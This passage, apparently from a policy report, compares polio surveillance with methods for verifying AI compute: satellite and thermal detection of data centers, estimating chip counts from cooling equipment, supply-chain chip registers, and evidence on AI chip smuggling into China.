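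Health officials use cases of paralysis not caused by polio to check that the system is working. A country should find at least one such case each year for every 100,000 children under 15. If it finds fewer, it is probably missing polio as well. But ECDC calls this surveillance a blunt tool, because the virus may have spread widely before it paralyses anyone.

Testing sewage can give an earlier sign of polio. A gram of an infected person's stool can contain several million virus particles, whether or not the person feels ill. Workers collect untreated sewage downstream of the neighbourhoods most at risk, and a laboratory concentrates the sample and tests it for poliovirus. If there is enough virus, the laboratory also reads part of its genetic code. Because the virus mutates as it spreads, scientists can use this code to tell which samples are related and roughly how long a strain has been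 circulating.

#### Israel, 2013

Israel had been free of wild polio transmission since 1988. On April 9, 2013, workers took a sewage sample in Rahat, a Bedouin town in the south. Seven weeks later, on May 28, the sample was found to contain wild type 1 virus related to strains found in Egypt. Laboratories then tested stored samples and found that the virus had been in the country since at least February. *Modeling the spread of polio in an IPV-vaccinated population* gives this chronology.

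Between 90% and 95% of people in the region had been vaccinated, but the virus still circulated silently, which *Lessons learned from the 2009–2010 H1N1 outbreak* attributes to Israel's switch from the oral vaccine to the injected one in 2004. The injected vaccine worked as intended and nobody became paralysed, but paralysis was the only sign that would have alerted doctors to the outbreak.

By September, laboratories had found the virus in 87 of 220 samples, including some from central Israel. The health ministry extended sampling to sewage systems serving up to 80% of the population, tested weekly instead of monthly, and added the oral vaccine to its routine programme. *Vaccination uptake and income inequalities within a mass vaccination campaign* reports that all sites were consistently negative by August 2014. The WHO certified Israel polio-free again in April 2015.

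#### New York, 2022

In New York, the first sign of poliovirus was a case of paralysis. An unvaccinated young adult in Rockland County went to hospital in June 2022 with fever and weak legs. On July 18 the state told the CDC that the patient's stool contained type 2 poliovirus. It was a vaccine-derived strain, which can arise when the weakened virus in the oral vaccine circulates among people with little immunity and regains the ability to cause paralysis. The patient hadn't been abroad during the likely period of exposure.

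Laboratories had been collecting local sewage to track COVID-19, so investigators could test old samples for polio. *Public Health Response to a Case of Paralytic Poliomyelitis* (Link-Gelles, Lutterloh and colleagues, 2022) reports related virus in samples from up to 25 days before the patient's first symptoms. Routine testing for polio might therefore have given a warning before the patient fell ill, but not if results had taken seven weeks, as in Israel. Ten changes in the virus's genetic code suggested that it had been spreading for up to a year in an unknown location.

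In *Wastewater Testing and Detection of Poliovirus Type 2* (2022), Ryerson, Lang and colleagues tracked the outbreak by testing 1,076 samples from 48 sewage systems in 13 counties. They found type 2 virus in 89 samples from 10 systems and linked 82 of those samples to the patient's strain. Three counties had repeated positives over months, which suggested continuing local spread.

Nobody knew how many people had caught the virus. Type 2 poliovirus paralyses about one in 1,900 unvaccinated people it infects, so one paralysed patient might suggest roughly 1,900 infections, but a single case is a very weak basis for an estimate. The sewage tests detected the virus but did not measure how many people were shedding it.

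Sewage samples cannot identify the people who are infected. The WHO recommends sampling points that serve 300,000 people or fewer, and many American sewage systems serve over five times as many. A commuter or visitor can also leave virus far from home, so one positive sample does not establish that it is spreading locally. Sewage samples miss homes without a sewer connection, so a negative result doesn't prove that an area is free of polio. To find individual carriers, investigators have to collect stool from people, as they did in several Israeli towns.

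Officials can still use sewage results to decide where to vaccinate, although Ryerson and colleagues point out that they could have identified many of the same places from low vaccination rates near the patient. In Rockland County, only 60.3% of children under two had received three doses, and in one zip code only 37.3% had. The county opened vaccination clinics four days after the state notified the CDC, but too few people came to raise those rates meaningfully.

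### Polio in 2026

Wild polio remains endemic in Afghanistan and Pakistan. VOA's *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan* (2026), published in October, gives 48 cases worldwide for the year so far, 42 of them in Afghanistan and 6 in Pakistan. There were 52 in all of 2025, but only 21 in Afghanistan, where the Taliban banned house-to-house vaccination in September 2024.

By mid-August, Afghanistan had 19 cases and Pakistan had 3, but Pakistan had 118 positive sewage samples and Afghanistan had 58. The sewage samples show that the virus was circulating in Pakistan far more widely than three paralysed children would suggest. They don't show that Pakistan had more infections than Afghanistan, because the totals depend partly on how many samples each country takes.

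Pakistan's response is larger than any ring vaccination would require. Arab News' *Pakistan reports ninth polio case of 2026 as vaccination drive continues* (2026) describes a week in November when health workers aimed to vaccinate about 24 million children under five. Pakistan had found nine cases since January, and this was its fifth major campaign of the year.

The programme's first deadline for eradication was 2000. WHO's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2025) gives the current targets as 2027 for wild polio and 2029 for vaccine-derived type 2. Proving that the virus has gone will also take time, because a long period without paralysis is weaker evidence than one without a smallpox rash. In 2005, doctors in Minnesota found vaccine-derived virus in several unvaccinated children who had no symptoms, and its genetic changes indicated that it had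 been circulating undetected somewhere for at least two years. WHO declared Africa free of wild polio in 2020, after four years without a new case. A similar wait in Afghanistan and Pakistan after the cases of late 2026 would end in late 2030.

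## Large data centers seen from space and on the power grid

The buildings that hold the chips are the most visible trace of AI development. OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, needs a plot larger than 450 soccer fields and a few thousand construction workers, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Anyone can buy a satellite picture of it. Epoch AI also keeps a public database of such data centers, which is a good test of how much outsiders can learn from these sites.

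At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI's data center database listed 99 sites. Their computing equipment could draw 15.7 gigawatts, or 20.4 gigawatts with cooling and other overheads, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. The database counts neighbouring buildings as one data center if they run specialised AI chips and share an operator or hardware owner. As a rule of thumb, the buildings should be less than 10 kilometres apart.

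### How a site gets into the database

The search for large data centers usually starts with text. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media posts among its leads. For example, The New York Times alerted Epoch's researchers to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. In satellite images of Madison County, they found a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings that matched an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. They also find sites by accident. While looking for a Meta data center in New Albany, Ohio, they came across others that belonged to Amazon and Microsoft.

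Warehouses and factories can be just as big, so the researchers look for three features together:

- Cooling equipment stands around the building or on its roof, usually as rectangular units with fans on top.
- Backup generators, most of them diesel, form a row along the building.
- A substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States it usually looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it, but in China it is often indoors.

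Permits provide some details that satellite images don't show. American data centers normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel generators pollute. The application may give the number and size of the generators, the address, the owner and even blueprints. Many local governments post these documents online, but the rules vary widely by location, and no documents are available for some sites.

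The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by an analyst who also worked on the database, concludes that satellite pictures are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic. The pictures work much better once somebody has said roughly where to look. Checking a reported location in this way is closer to following up rumors of smallpox than to India's village-by-village searches.

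### From fans to chips

Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher on the project, told 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that cooling is "a very useful clue for figuring out the power consumption". Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the heat has to leave the building. The researchers count the cooling units and their fans, measure them, and compare them with the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. Epoch AI then works in three steps:

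1. IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead. IT power is what the computing equipment can draw. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.
2. Facility power = IT power × a factor for cooling and other losses. The default is 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others.
3. Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × overheads for the equipment around it). For servers that Nvidia doesn't make, the overheads multiply the chip's own power by 1.74.

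The third step depends on the type of chip, which pictures of a finished building don't show. The researchers usually infer it from estimates of which chips the company had recently acquired.

Product specifications suggest that a site's true cooling capacity could be twice or half the estimate. In practice the errors have been smaller. Where the researchers could check the model against another figure, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. They estimate that 80% of their IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. However, they had adjusted the model partly to fit the comparison figures, so the match is weaker evidence of accuracy than a blind test would be.

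One of the best matches between an estimate of cooling capacity and a permit comes from Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. Researchers counted seven cooling towers at one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the IT power of each building at 79 megawatts, so even a correct figure for cooling capacity can leave a lot of doubt about how much power the chips draw.

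The researchers can also misread what they see. They first mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and the model's estimate was 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, although one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into the same space, but for now it is an exception among large sites, which should be the easiest to identify from outside.

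### Abilene, building by building

The Abilene site has eight buildings of 103 megawatts each. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* uses pictures, official filings and company statements to date each stage.

| Date | Evidence | Estimated IT power in use |
|---|---|---|
| May 31, 2024 | Workers begin clearing land | 0 MW |
| September 26, 2025 | Building 1 looks finished, with cars neatly parked; trucks and construction equipment remain at Building 2 | 103 MW |
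| December 24, 2025 | A filing gives this as Building 2's completion date, and a January image fits | 206 MW |
| March 24, 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 look complete, but fewer cars are parked there | 206 MW |
| May 23, 2026 | Estimated start of Buildings 3 and 4 | 412 MW |
| September 10, 2026 | Oracle announces that it has delivered six buildings | 618 MW |
| November 1, 2026 | Estimated start of Buildings 7 and 8 | 824 MW |

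The researchers think Building 1 holds about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment use about 2.1 kilowatts. Each chip does the work of a little over 2.5 H100s, so the building has the computing power of about 127,000 H100s. Eight such buildings have the computing power of about 1,019,000.

Several kinds of evidence support the power figure. Six separate estimates of the total power per building, including cooling, ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the researchers settled on 147. In September an Oracle executive told investors that the six finished buildings had 618 megawatts, or exactly 103 per building. This is not a clean test of the method, because the developer, Crusoe, had already published that per-building figure.

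Start dates are harder to determine. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in March, but Oracle implied in a statement a month later that only the first two were running. The November date for the last two buildings is extrapolated from how long Building 3 took.

The pictures gave a long warning, since Building 1 took 16 months from the first land clearing to full operation. Smallpox patients were already infectious when their rash appeared, whereas a site like Abilene is visible for more than a year before anyone can train a model there. This warning only covers new construction, because a company can start a more dangerous kind of training in an existing building without changing anything outside.

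The largest site is now Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI lists it at 1,246 megawatts of IT power and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. Three days earlier, Epoch AI had listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts and ranked Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first by power, at 1,037 megawatts. The jump presumably reflects an updated entry rather than three days of construction, and it shows that these rankings are provisional.

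The biggest sites are becoming easier to see. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It projects that the largest site under way, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, will reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

### Checking what companies say

Satellite pictures can also be used to check announcements. The Federation of American Scientists study follows a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna, the company building it, announced on October 15, 2024, that it had broken ground. A free image from the day before shows disturbed earth inside the outline of the site, which supports the claim.

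On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from April 3 shows the foundations still unfinished, and the steel seems to have neared completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. But it had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 as the opening date for the first phase alone.

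At xAI's first Colossus site, in Memphis, the local utility had published the capacity of two substations, and the study's analyst inferred from the size of a third that it could supply about 150 megawatts. The utility's later statements roughly matched this estimate. According to the study, permits at the site covered 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35 by April 2025. Residents complained, and the company began removing the extra turbines; a satellite image from October shows 12.

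The Memphis case is the closest one here to a villager reporting a smallpox rash, since people without official access used the pictures to challenge a powerful company. However, they were counting turbines, which is much easier than judging an AI project. A single recent high-resolution image can also cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars, and reading one well takes training.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers who study AI hardware, argued in late 2024 that satellite images have limited value for tracking computing power, because the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to determine from them. According to the study, images can still confirm visible construction and give a broad idea of capacity. Evidence since then supports both views. Outsiders can estimate power fairly well at many large sites, but at Colossus the cooling equipment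 was consistent with anything from 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published figure was 300. Outsiders also still need other records to work out which chips a site contains.

#### What heat adds

Ordinary satellite images show whether a building is finished more reliably than whether it is running, but they sometimes contain signs of operation. At Meta's site in Eagle Mountain, Utah, coloured streaks on the cooling fans indicated that the blades were turning. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats these streaks and the parked cars as strong evidence that two buildings were in operation.

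Thermal cameras measure the heat directly. At the Vineland data center, a 50-megawatt building had a reported startup date of October 2025 and a roof full of cooling units. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey that found the whole roof cold, from which SynMax concluded that the building was not yet running. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, but the inference is simple, since a busy data center of that size has to get rid of a lot of heat.

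Satellites can also take thermal images. SatVu (2025), which sells them, published one of a large site in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres. Warm and cold patches on the chillers and transformers show which parts of the site were active. But the site belongs to a company that was using its chips to mine bitcoin, and the heat from mining looks like the heat from AI.

### How much of the world's compute is on the map

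When the database opened in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated that these sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, and gave the share as about 15%. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) repeats the 15% but applies it to a later and larger total of 20.2 million chips.

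The share has since grown. Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity on November 6, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%.

Either way, the missing part isn't necessarily secret. The researchers look for the largest sites first, have covered the United States more thoroughly than other countries, and mostly leave out data centers that opened before 2024. The 45% is therefore the share that one small organisation has mapped so far, using mostly public sources, and not a measure of how well satellites can detect data centers. A government could presumably map more. The gap is still a concern because the database is weakest on sites below 100 megawatts, which could add up to a lot of compute.

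### Following the signal down in size

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory wanted to know at what size a data center stops being recognisable, to test whether inspectors could enforce a treaty as the amount of compute needed for a dangerous model falls. The table combines their analysis with sites from the database. The load for the largest size is ten times their figure for the next largest.

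| H100-equivalents | Continuous power load | Cooling equipment | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Large arrays that analysts can usually count from space | Other very large data centers, bitcoin mines, heavy industry |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual for so small a building | Hundreds of data centers, factories, large hospital and university campuses |
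| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses |
| 100 | About 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | A large share of all commercial buildings |

#### 100,000 H100-equivalents

The Eagle Mountain site is in this range, with 133 megawatts and 151,000 H100-equivalents. A site this big is easy to see unless somebody is trying to hide it. The expense, the land and the power supply also leave records, and hundreds of people know about the site.

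#### 10,000 H100-equivalents

A 10-megawatt site still stands out, mainly because its cooling equipment is large for the size of the building. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the chips and equipment fit in about 2,000 square metres. Among American commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres, 43% have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. The towers on smaller buildings tend to be compact rooftop units, whereas a 10-megawatt site needs tall arrays on the ground. The database includes a site not much larger, which Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* lists at 16 megawatts and 20,000 H100-equivalents. Analysts could count 17 cooling units on the roof of one building there before the builders had finished its walls.

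Electricity use is a second clue, because a data center's load is high and nearly flat, while most commercial buildings use much more power by day than by night. Utilities could search their records for this pattern, but they would also find bitcoin mines, smelters, paper mills and chemical plants, which run around the clock too. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined estimated capacity of 10,275 megawatts. In 2023, Pilz and Heim estimated that there were probably between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide. Most of these were not for AI at the time.

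#### 1,000 H100-equivalents

One-megawatt data centers don't have cooling towers, which are only economical above about 5 to 10 megawatts. Manufacturers' designs for data centers of this size use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or on a concrete pad. Hospitals and hotels have the same chillers. There are somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers of at least one megawatt, and many other businesses also draw a steady megawatt.

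#### 100 H100-equivalents

The facility fits in a 12-metre container. Its outdoor cooling units are a type found on 43% of American commercial buildings, and its 100-kilowatt load would not stand out among millions of other customers' loads. Even detailed drone photographs would show nothing unusual. A site this small also needs few staff and little paperwork, so an employee or a document is less likely to reveal it.

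These sizes measure computing work, and each unit of it needs less and less power. Abilene uses about 0.8 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent, so 10,000 of them would need about 8 megawatts. Epoch AI projects that a fifth building in Omaha, due in July 2028, will add about 401,000 H100-equivalents for 79 megawatts. At that rate, 10,000 would need only about 2 megawatts and would look much more like a hotel or hospital. Better algorithms would make training even harder to detect by reducing the computing work itself, and so would spreading it over many small sites.

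### A program that looks for data centers

The best direct evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold comes from a program Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample. It missed all four sites below 10 megawatts in the sample, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

Four sites are too few to establish how well the program detects small data centers. Even if it detected half of them on average, it would miss all four about 6% of the time (0.5<sup>4</sup>). None of the missed sites was between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true limit could lie anywhere in that range.

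A perfect score on large sites can mislead in the same way. A program that misses one large site in ten would still find all of a sample of 30 about 4% of the time (0.9<sup>30</sup>). The result above 10 megawatts is more believable because it agrees with what engineers know about cooling. But it comes from one study, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip limit depends on it.

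They give no false-alarm rate for the program, which would matter at least as much as the misses to anyone searching a whole country.

#### Why a small false-alarm rate matters

A hypothetical country has 100 undeclared data centers and a million ordinary buildings roughly the size of a data center. A program that detects every data center but mistakes 1% of the ordinary buildings for one would flag 100 data centers and 10,000 ordinary buildings. Only about one flagged building in a hundred would be a data center, and inspectors visiting ten a day would need almost three years to check them all.

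The general formula is

share of flagged buildings that are real = (C × s) ÷ (C × s + N × f)

where C is the number of undeclared data centers, s is the sensitivity, N is the number of ordinary buildings and f is the false-alarm rate, which is one minus the specificity. With C at 100, s at 100% and N at a million, the results are:

| False-alarm rate | Ordinary buildings flagged | Share of flagged buildings that are real |
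|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |

Even a program that correctly rules out 99.9% of ordinary buildings would send inspectors to the wrong place ten times out of eleven. Health officials accept similar odds when they look for polio, but they can settle each case with a stool test, while checking a building requires someone to get inside.

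Size strongly affects detection because it changes both the number of candidate buildings (N) and the false-alarm rate (f). Few ordinary buildings have a steady 10-megawatt load. If a country had 2,000 of them, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce only 20 false alarms. At 100 kilowatts, there are far more candidates, and the features that would distinguish a data center from other buildings are gone.

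A second signal can shorten the list. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining satellite pictures with power records because they consider the two independent. If power records also had a 1% false-alarm rate, and the mistakes were independent, checking them would cut the 10,000 false alarms to 100. But some of the mistakes would not be independent. For example, a bitcoin mine has both the cooling equipment and the flat load, so it would probably stay on the list after both checks.

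### Sites that someone wants to hide

The limits described so far apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think even a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice if someone tried to hide it, although they consider this difficult at the upper end.

However, they caution that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that do not appear in open research. An agency can combine satellite images with informants, intercepted messages and sales records, and it can monitor the same suspicious building for years. Nobody outside the agencies can say how much smaller a site they could detect this way. Public evidence shows what volunteers and small research groups can find, but a government planning a secret project would also have to worry about what intelligence agencies can find.

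*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an extreme case, a 100,000-chip data center on the seabed. The paper found that the center would be hard to detect once running, but that observers would be much more likely to notice its construction and maintenance. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and satellites can track them. Large training runs also need frequent repairs. When Meta trained one of its models on 16,384 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Teague et al. therefore consider an underwater site an unlikely choice.

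A data center is easiest to recognise during construction, which takes months and changes the landscape. Once finished, the building may look the same for years, so observers who start watching then are less likely to identify it.

### Who is using the chips

A satellite picture can't show who is using a data center or what the chips are doing. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists SpaceXAI, its competitor Anthropic, and the coding company Cursor as users of that site in August 2026, but this information did not come from satellite pictures. AI companies rent much of their computing power, and the terms are often secret. Epoch AI's entry for Omaha names Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative.

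Thermal images and power records can show that a site is busy, but not what work it is doing. Training produces distinctive traffic between the chips, but that traffic stays on the network inside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the data passing in and out to be modest and intermittent.

Finding out what a data center is doing therefore takes an inspection. This may be manageable for the very largest sites, since there are only 99 in the database, but owners and governments would have to let inspectors in, and the inspectors would have to be able to check what is running.

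## Chip purchases: following the hardware from the factory

Inspectors can only visit data centers they know about, and a building with 5,000 AI chips may look like many others. But very few factories can make these chips, so a government could count them as they leave the factory and follow them to the buildings where they are installed.

Nobody could count smallpox infections at their origin the way chips can be counted at the factory. The closest thing to a chip register was the WHO's list of laboratories that held the virus, which covered only declared stocks.

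### A short supply chain

The factories depend on a handful of suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten identify four bottlenecks:

| What an AI chip needs | Purpose | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | Print the smallest circuit patterns on silicon | ASML alone |
| Advanced logic | Does the calculations | TSMC, almost entirely |
| High-bandwidth memory | Feeds data to the logic fast enough to keep it busy | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
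| Advanced packaging | Joins logic and memory into one unit | Mostly TSMC, with no rival of similar scale |

Counts from different stages can also be checked against one another. A company that secretly packaged an extra 100,000 chips would need memory for all of them, and would have bought it from one of three firms.

Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. If monitoring failed, governments could stop production at the few sites that matter. However, they judge only whether this is technically feasible, not whether companies and governments would agree to it.

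### Why track chips rather than buildings

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue for tracking chips. They have in mind a treaty between states such as the United States and China, where the cheater would be a well-funded government.

They expect such a government to spread its chips across many sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each have as many chips as one site with 100,000, and each of the twenty would draw only about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Even if splitting the work made a training run 30% more expensive, a state could afford it. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide each site "if they have the chips to begin with". Controlling the supply of chips would therefore limit the number of hidden sites, even if nobody could find them.

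This argument depends on whether developers can train a large model across many distant sites. Google had already trained its Gemini models across several data centers in 2024, but it used very large groups of chips and its own fast network. Training across twenty small sites with slower connections would be harder, and Scher and Thiergart say they don't know how far the technique will develop.

They also argue that chips are closer to what a treaty would regulate. More than 80% of the electricity data centers used in 2024 went to work other than AI. Inspectors who started with buildings would have to visit hundreds or thousands of them, some running classified government networks, just to check for AI chips. Starting with the chips would avoid most of those visits. Chips are therefore a more specific sign of AI than buildings are, but hardly a more specific sign of dangerous AI, since the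 same chips are also used to choose advertisements and answer customers' questions.

Their last argument is that the supply chain is short, since fewer than 20 factories make the relevant chips. They still recommend watching data centers as well, and think that alone may be enough when a government is only regulating its own companies.

Chip tracking also loses less of its effectiveness than satellite surveillance as smaller projects become a concern, because a register lists each chip whatever the size of the site it goes to. Small thefts would matter more, however, because a project that needs only 1,000 chips could get them from a loss too small to show up in worldwide totals.

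### Who owns the chips

No government has published a register of this kind. The best public substitute is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which estimates how much of the world's AI computing power each large company holds. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

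Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. This appears to be a measure of computing power rather than a count of physical chips.

Epoch AI bases its estimates on sales figures rather than on tracking individual chips. Nvidia tells investors that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue, and the researchers divide that half among Microsoft, Meta and the others, using analysts' estimates and the companies' own spending. Some results can be checked. For example, the researchers' estimate of how many chips CoreWeave, a company that rents them out, had in operation implied revenue of about $4.9 billion for 2025, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion.

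Most of the 3.36 million probably belong to ordinary owners. Epoch AI lists small cloud companies, projects backed by national governments, research laboratories, and businesses that buy their own chips. Tesla alone has reported 120,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the untraced 4.5 million, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

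A limit of a million chips is not very reassuring. At theoretical top speed, a million H100s would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 28 hours. The same chips could fill a hundred sites of 10,000 each.

The limit is not firm either. Epoch AI's estimate for Google's own chips ranges from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a range wider than the unexplained million. A cluster of 10,000 is only 0.05% of the world total, so estimates this rough could miss it. The estimates also leave out Nvidia's unsold stock, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

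A buyer can move or resell chips after purchase, so even a traced chip may not be where people expect. Epoch AI estimates chip purchases, but its figures don't include the country where the chips are or the customers who rent them.

### The test from smuggling

American export controls have tested how well governments can follow chips. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips, and it widened the rule a year later. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that officials refuse licences for China unless an exception applies, and that the controls have no permanent legal framework.

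The export rules have changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the US government extended the licence requirement to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It relaxed this requirement in July, but China then restricted H20 imports. The US later allowed licensed sales of the stronger H200. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia had stopped making these sales by late 2026.

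Restricted chips have kept reaching China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the newsletter ChinaTalk, and Epoch AI have each estimated how many. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) compares their results. The ranges below are meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

| Period | Estimate by | H100-equivalents smuggled into China | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
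| 2024 | Epoch AI | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 |
| To the end of 2025 | ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| To the end of 2025 | Epoch AI | 663,000 | 294,000–1,593,000 |

The rough agreement is less impressive than it looks. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

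Epoch AI's central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's, and about as much as xAI had at the time. An accounting system could therefore correctly track 97% of the world's chips and still miss enough to supply a frontier developer.

#### How much of the trade comes to light

Epoch AI began by adding up the cases that prosecutors or journalists had made public, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Some of those chips may never have reached China, and other shipments went unnoticed. The calculation is roughly

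total smuggled = chips in known cases × share that really arrived ÷ share of the trade that came to light

Assuming half the chips in the known cases arrived, the total would be about 176,000 if those cases make up 80% of the trade, 564,000 if they make up a quarter, and 1.4 million if they make up only 10%. Epoch AI's own model is more elaborate but gives similar results from this evidence, with a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

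Nobody has measured the sensitivity of present methods, meaning the share of smuggled chips they detect. Epoch AI chose a median estimate of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Smuggled chips leave no lasting mark like the pockmarks that let smallpox researchers count missed cases.

Sales of restricted chips leave some independent traces. They aren't illegal in China, so traders could make them fairly openly, and in 2024 reporters for The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times each found between 70 and 100 sellers. Epoch AI used such reports to make a second estimate, of about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

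Customs records provide another check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Investigators could examine this gap for signs of smuggling, but it isn't proof, because two customs services may classify the same goods differently.

#### Cases and delays

In the largest prosecution, the US Justice Department accuses several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to a company that was sending them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that these servers held about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. Prosecutors specify a smaller amount for April and May 2025, alleging that $510 million worth reached China in those months.

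The public appears to have learned of the case about ten months after those deliveries. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports charges in March 2026 over billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, which fits this prosecution. Officials had suspicions earlier. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the export rules, had already put a hold on shipments to the buyer.

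Ten months is a long time compared with a training run. If the $510 million of servers had the same mix of chips as the full $2.5 billion, they were equivalent to about 29,000 H100s. Running together at top speed, they could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 40 days. Nothing suggests that one buyer used them all to train a single model, but if one had, a prosecution on this schedule would have come too late to stop it.

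Most cases are far smaller. For example, a plea deal in a case involving a company called Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. Together, these chips would draw a little over 2 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is well below the size at which satellite pictures have worked reliably.

The clearest example of chip accounting concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia's own inventory of the company's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. Comparing the two figures revealed a gap of about 50,000 chips without anyone having to search for a building, but it could not establish where those chips were. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of them went to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes continuing allegations that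 Megaspeed helped to supply restricted chips there.

Some American legislators want to pay for tips, as India did for news of smallpox. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which passed the Senate in May 2026 and went to the House. People who reported illegal exports would receive 10 to 30% of any resulting fines, and BIS would have 60 days to open an investigation into a credible report. The offer could reach employees of the sellers and buyers, who are best placed to notice a diversion because a passer-by can't tell that a crate of servers is going to the wrong country.

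### Asking a chip where it is

A chip that could prove its location would make diversion easier to notice. In the leading proposal, servers at known places send the chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so

greatest possible distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

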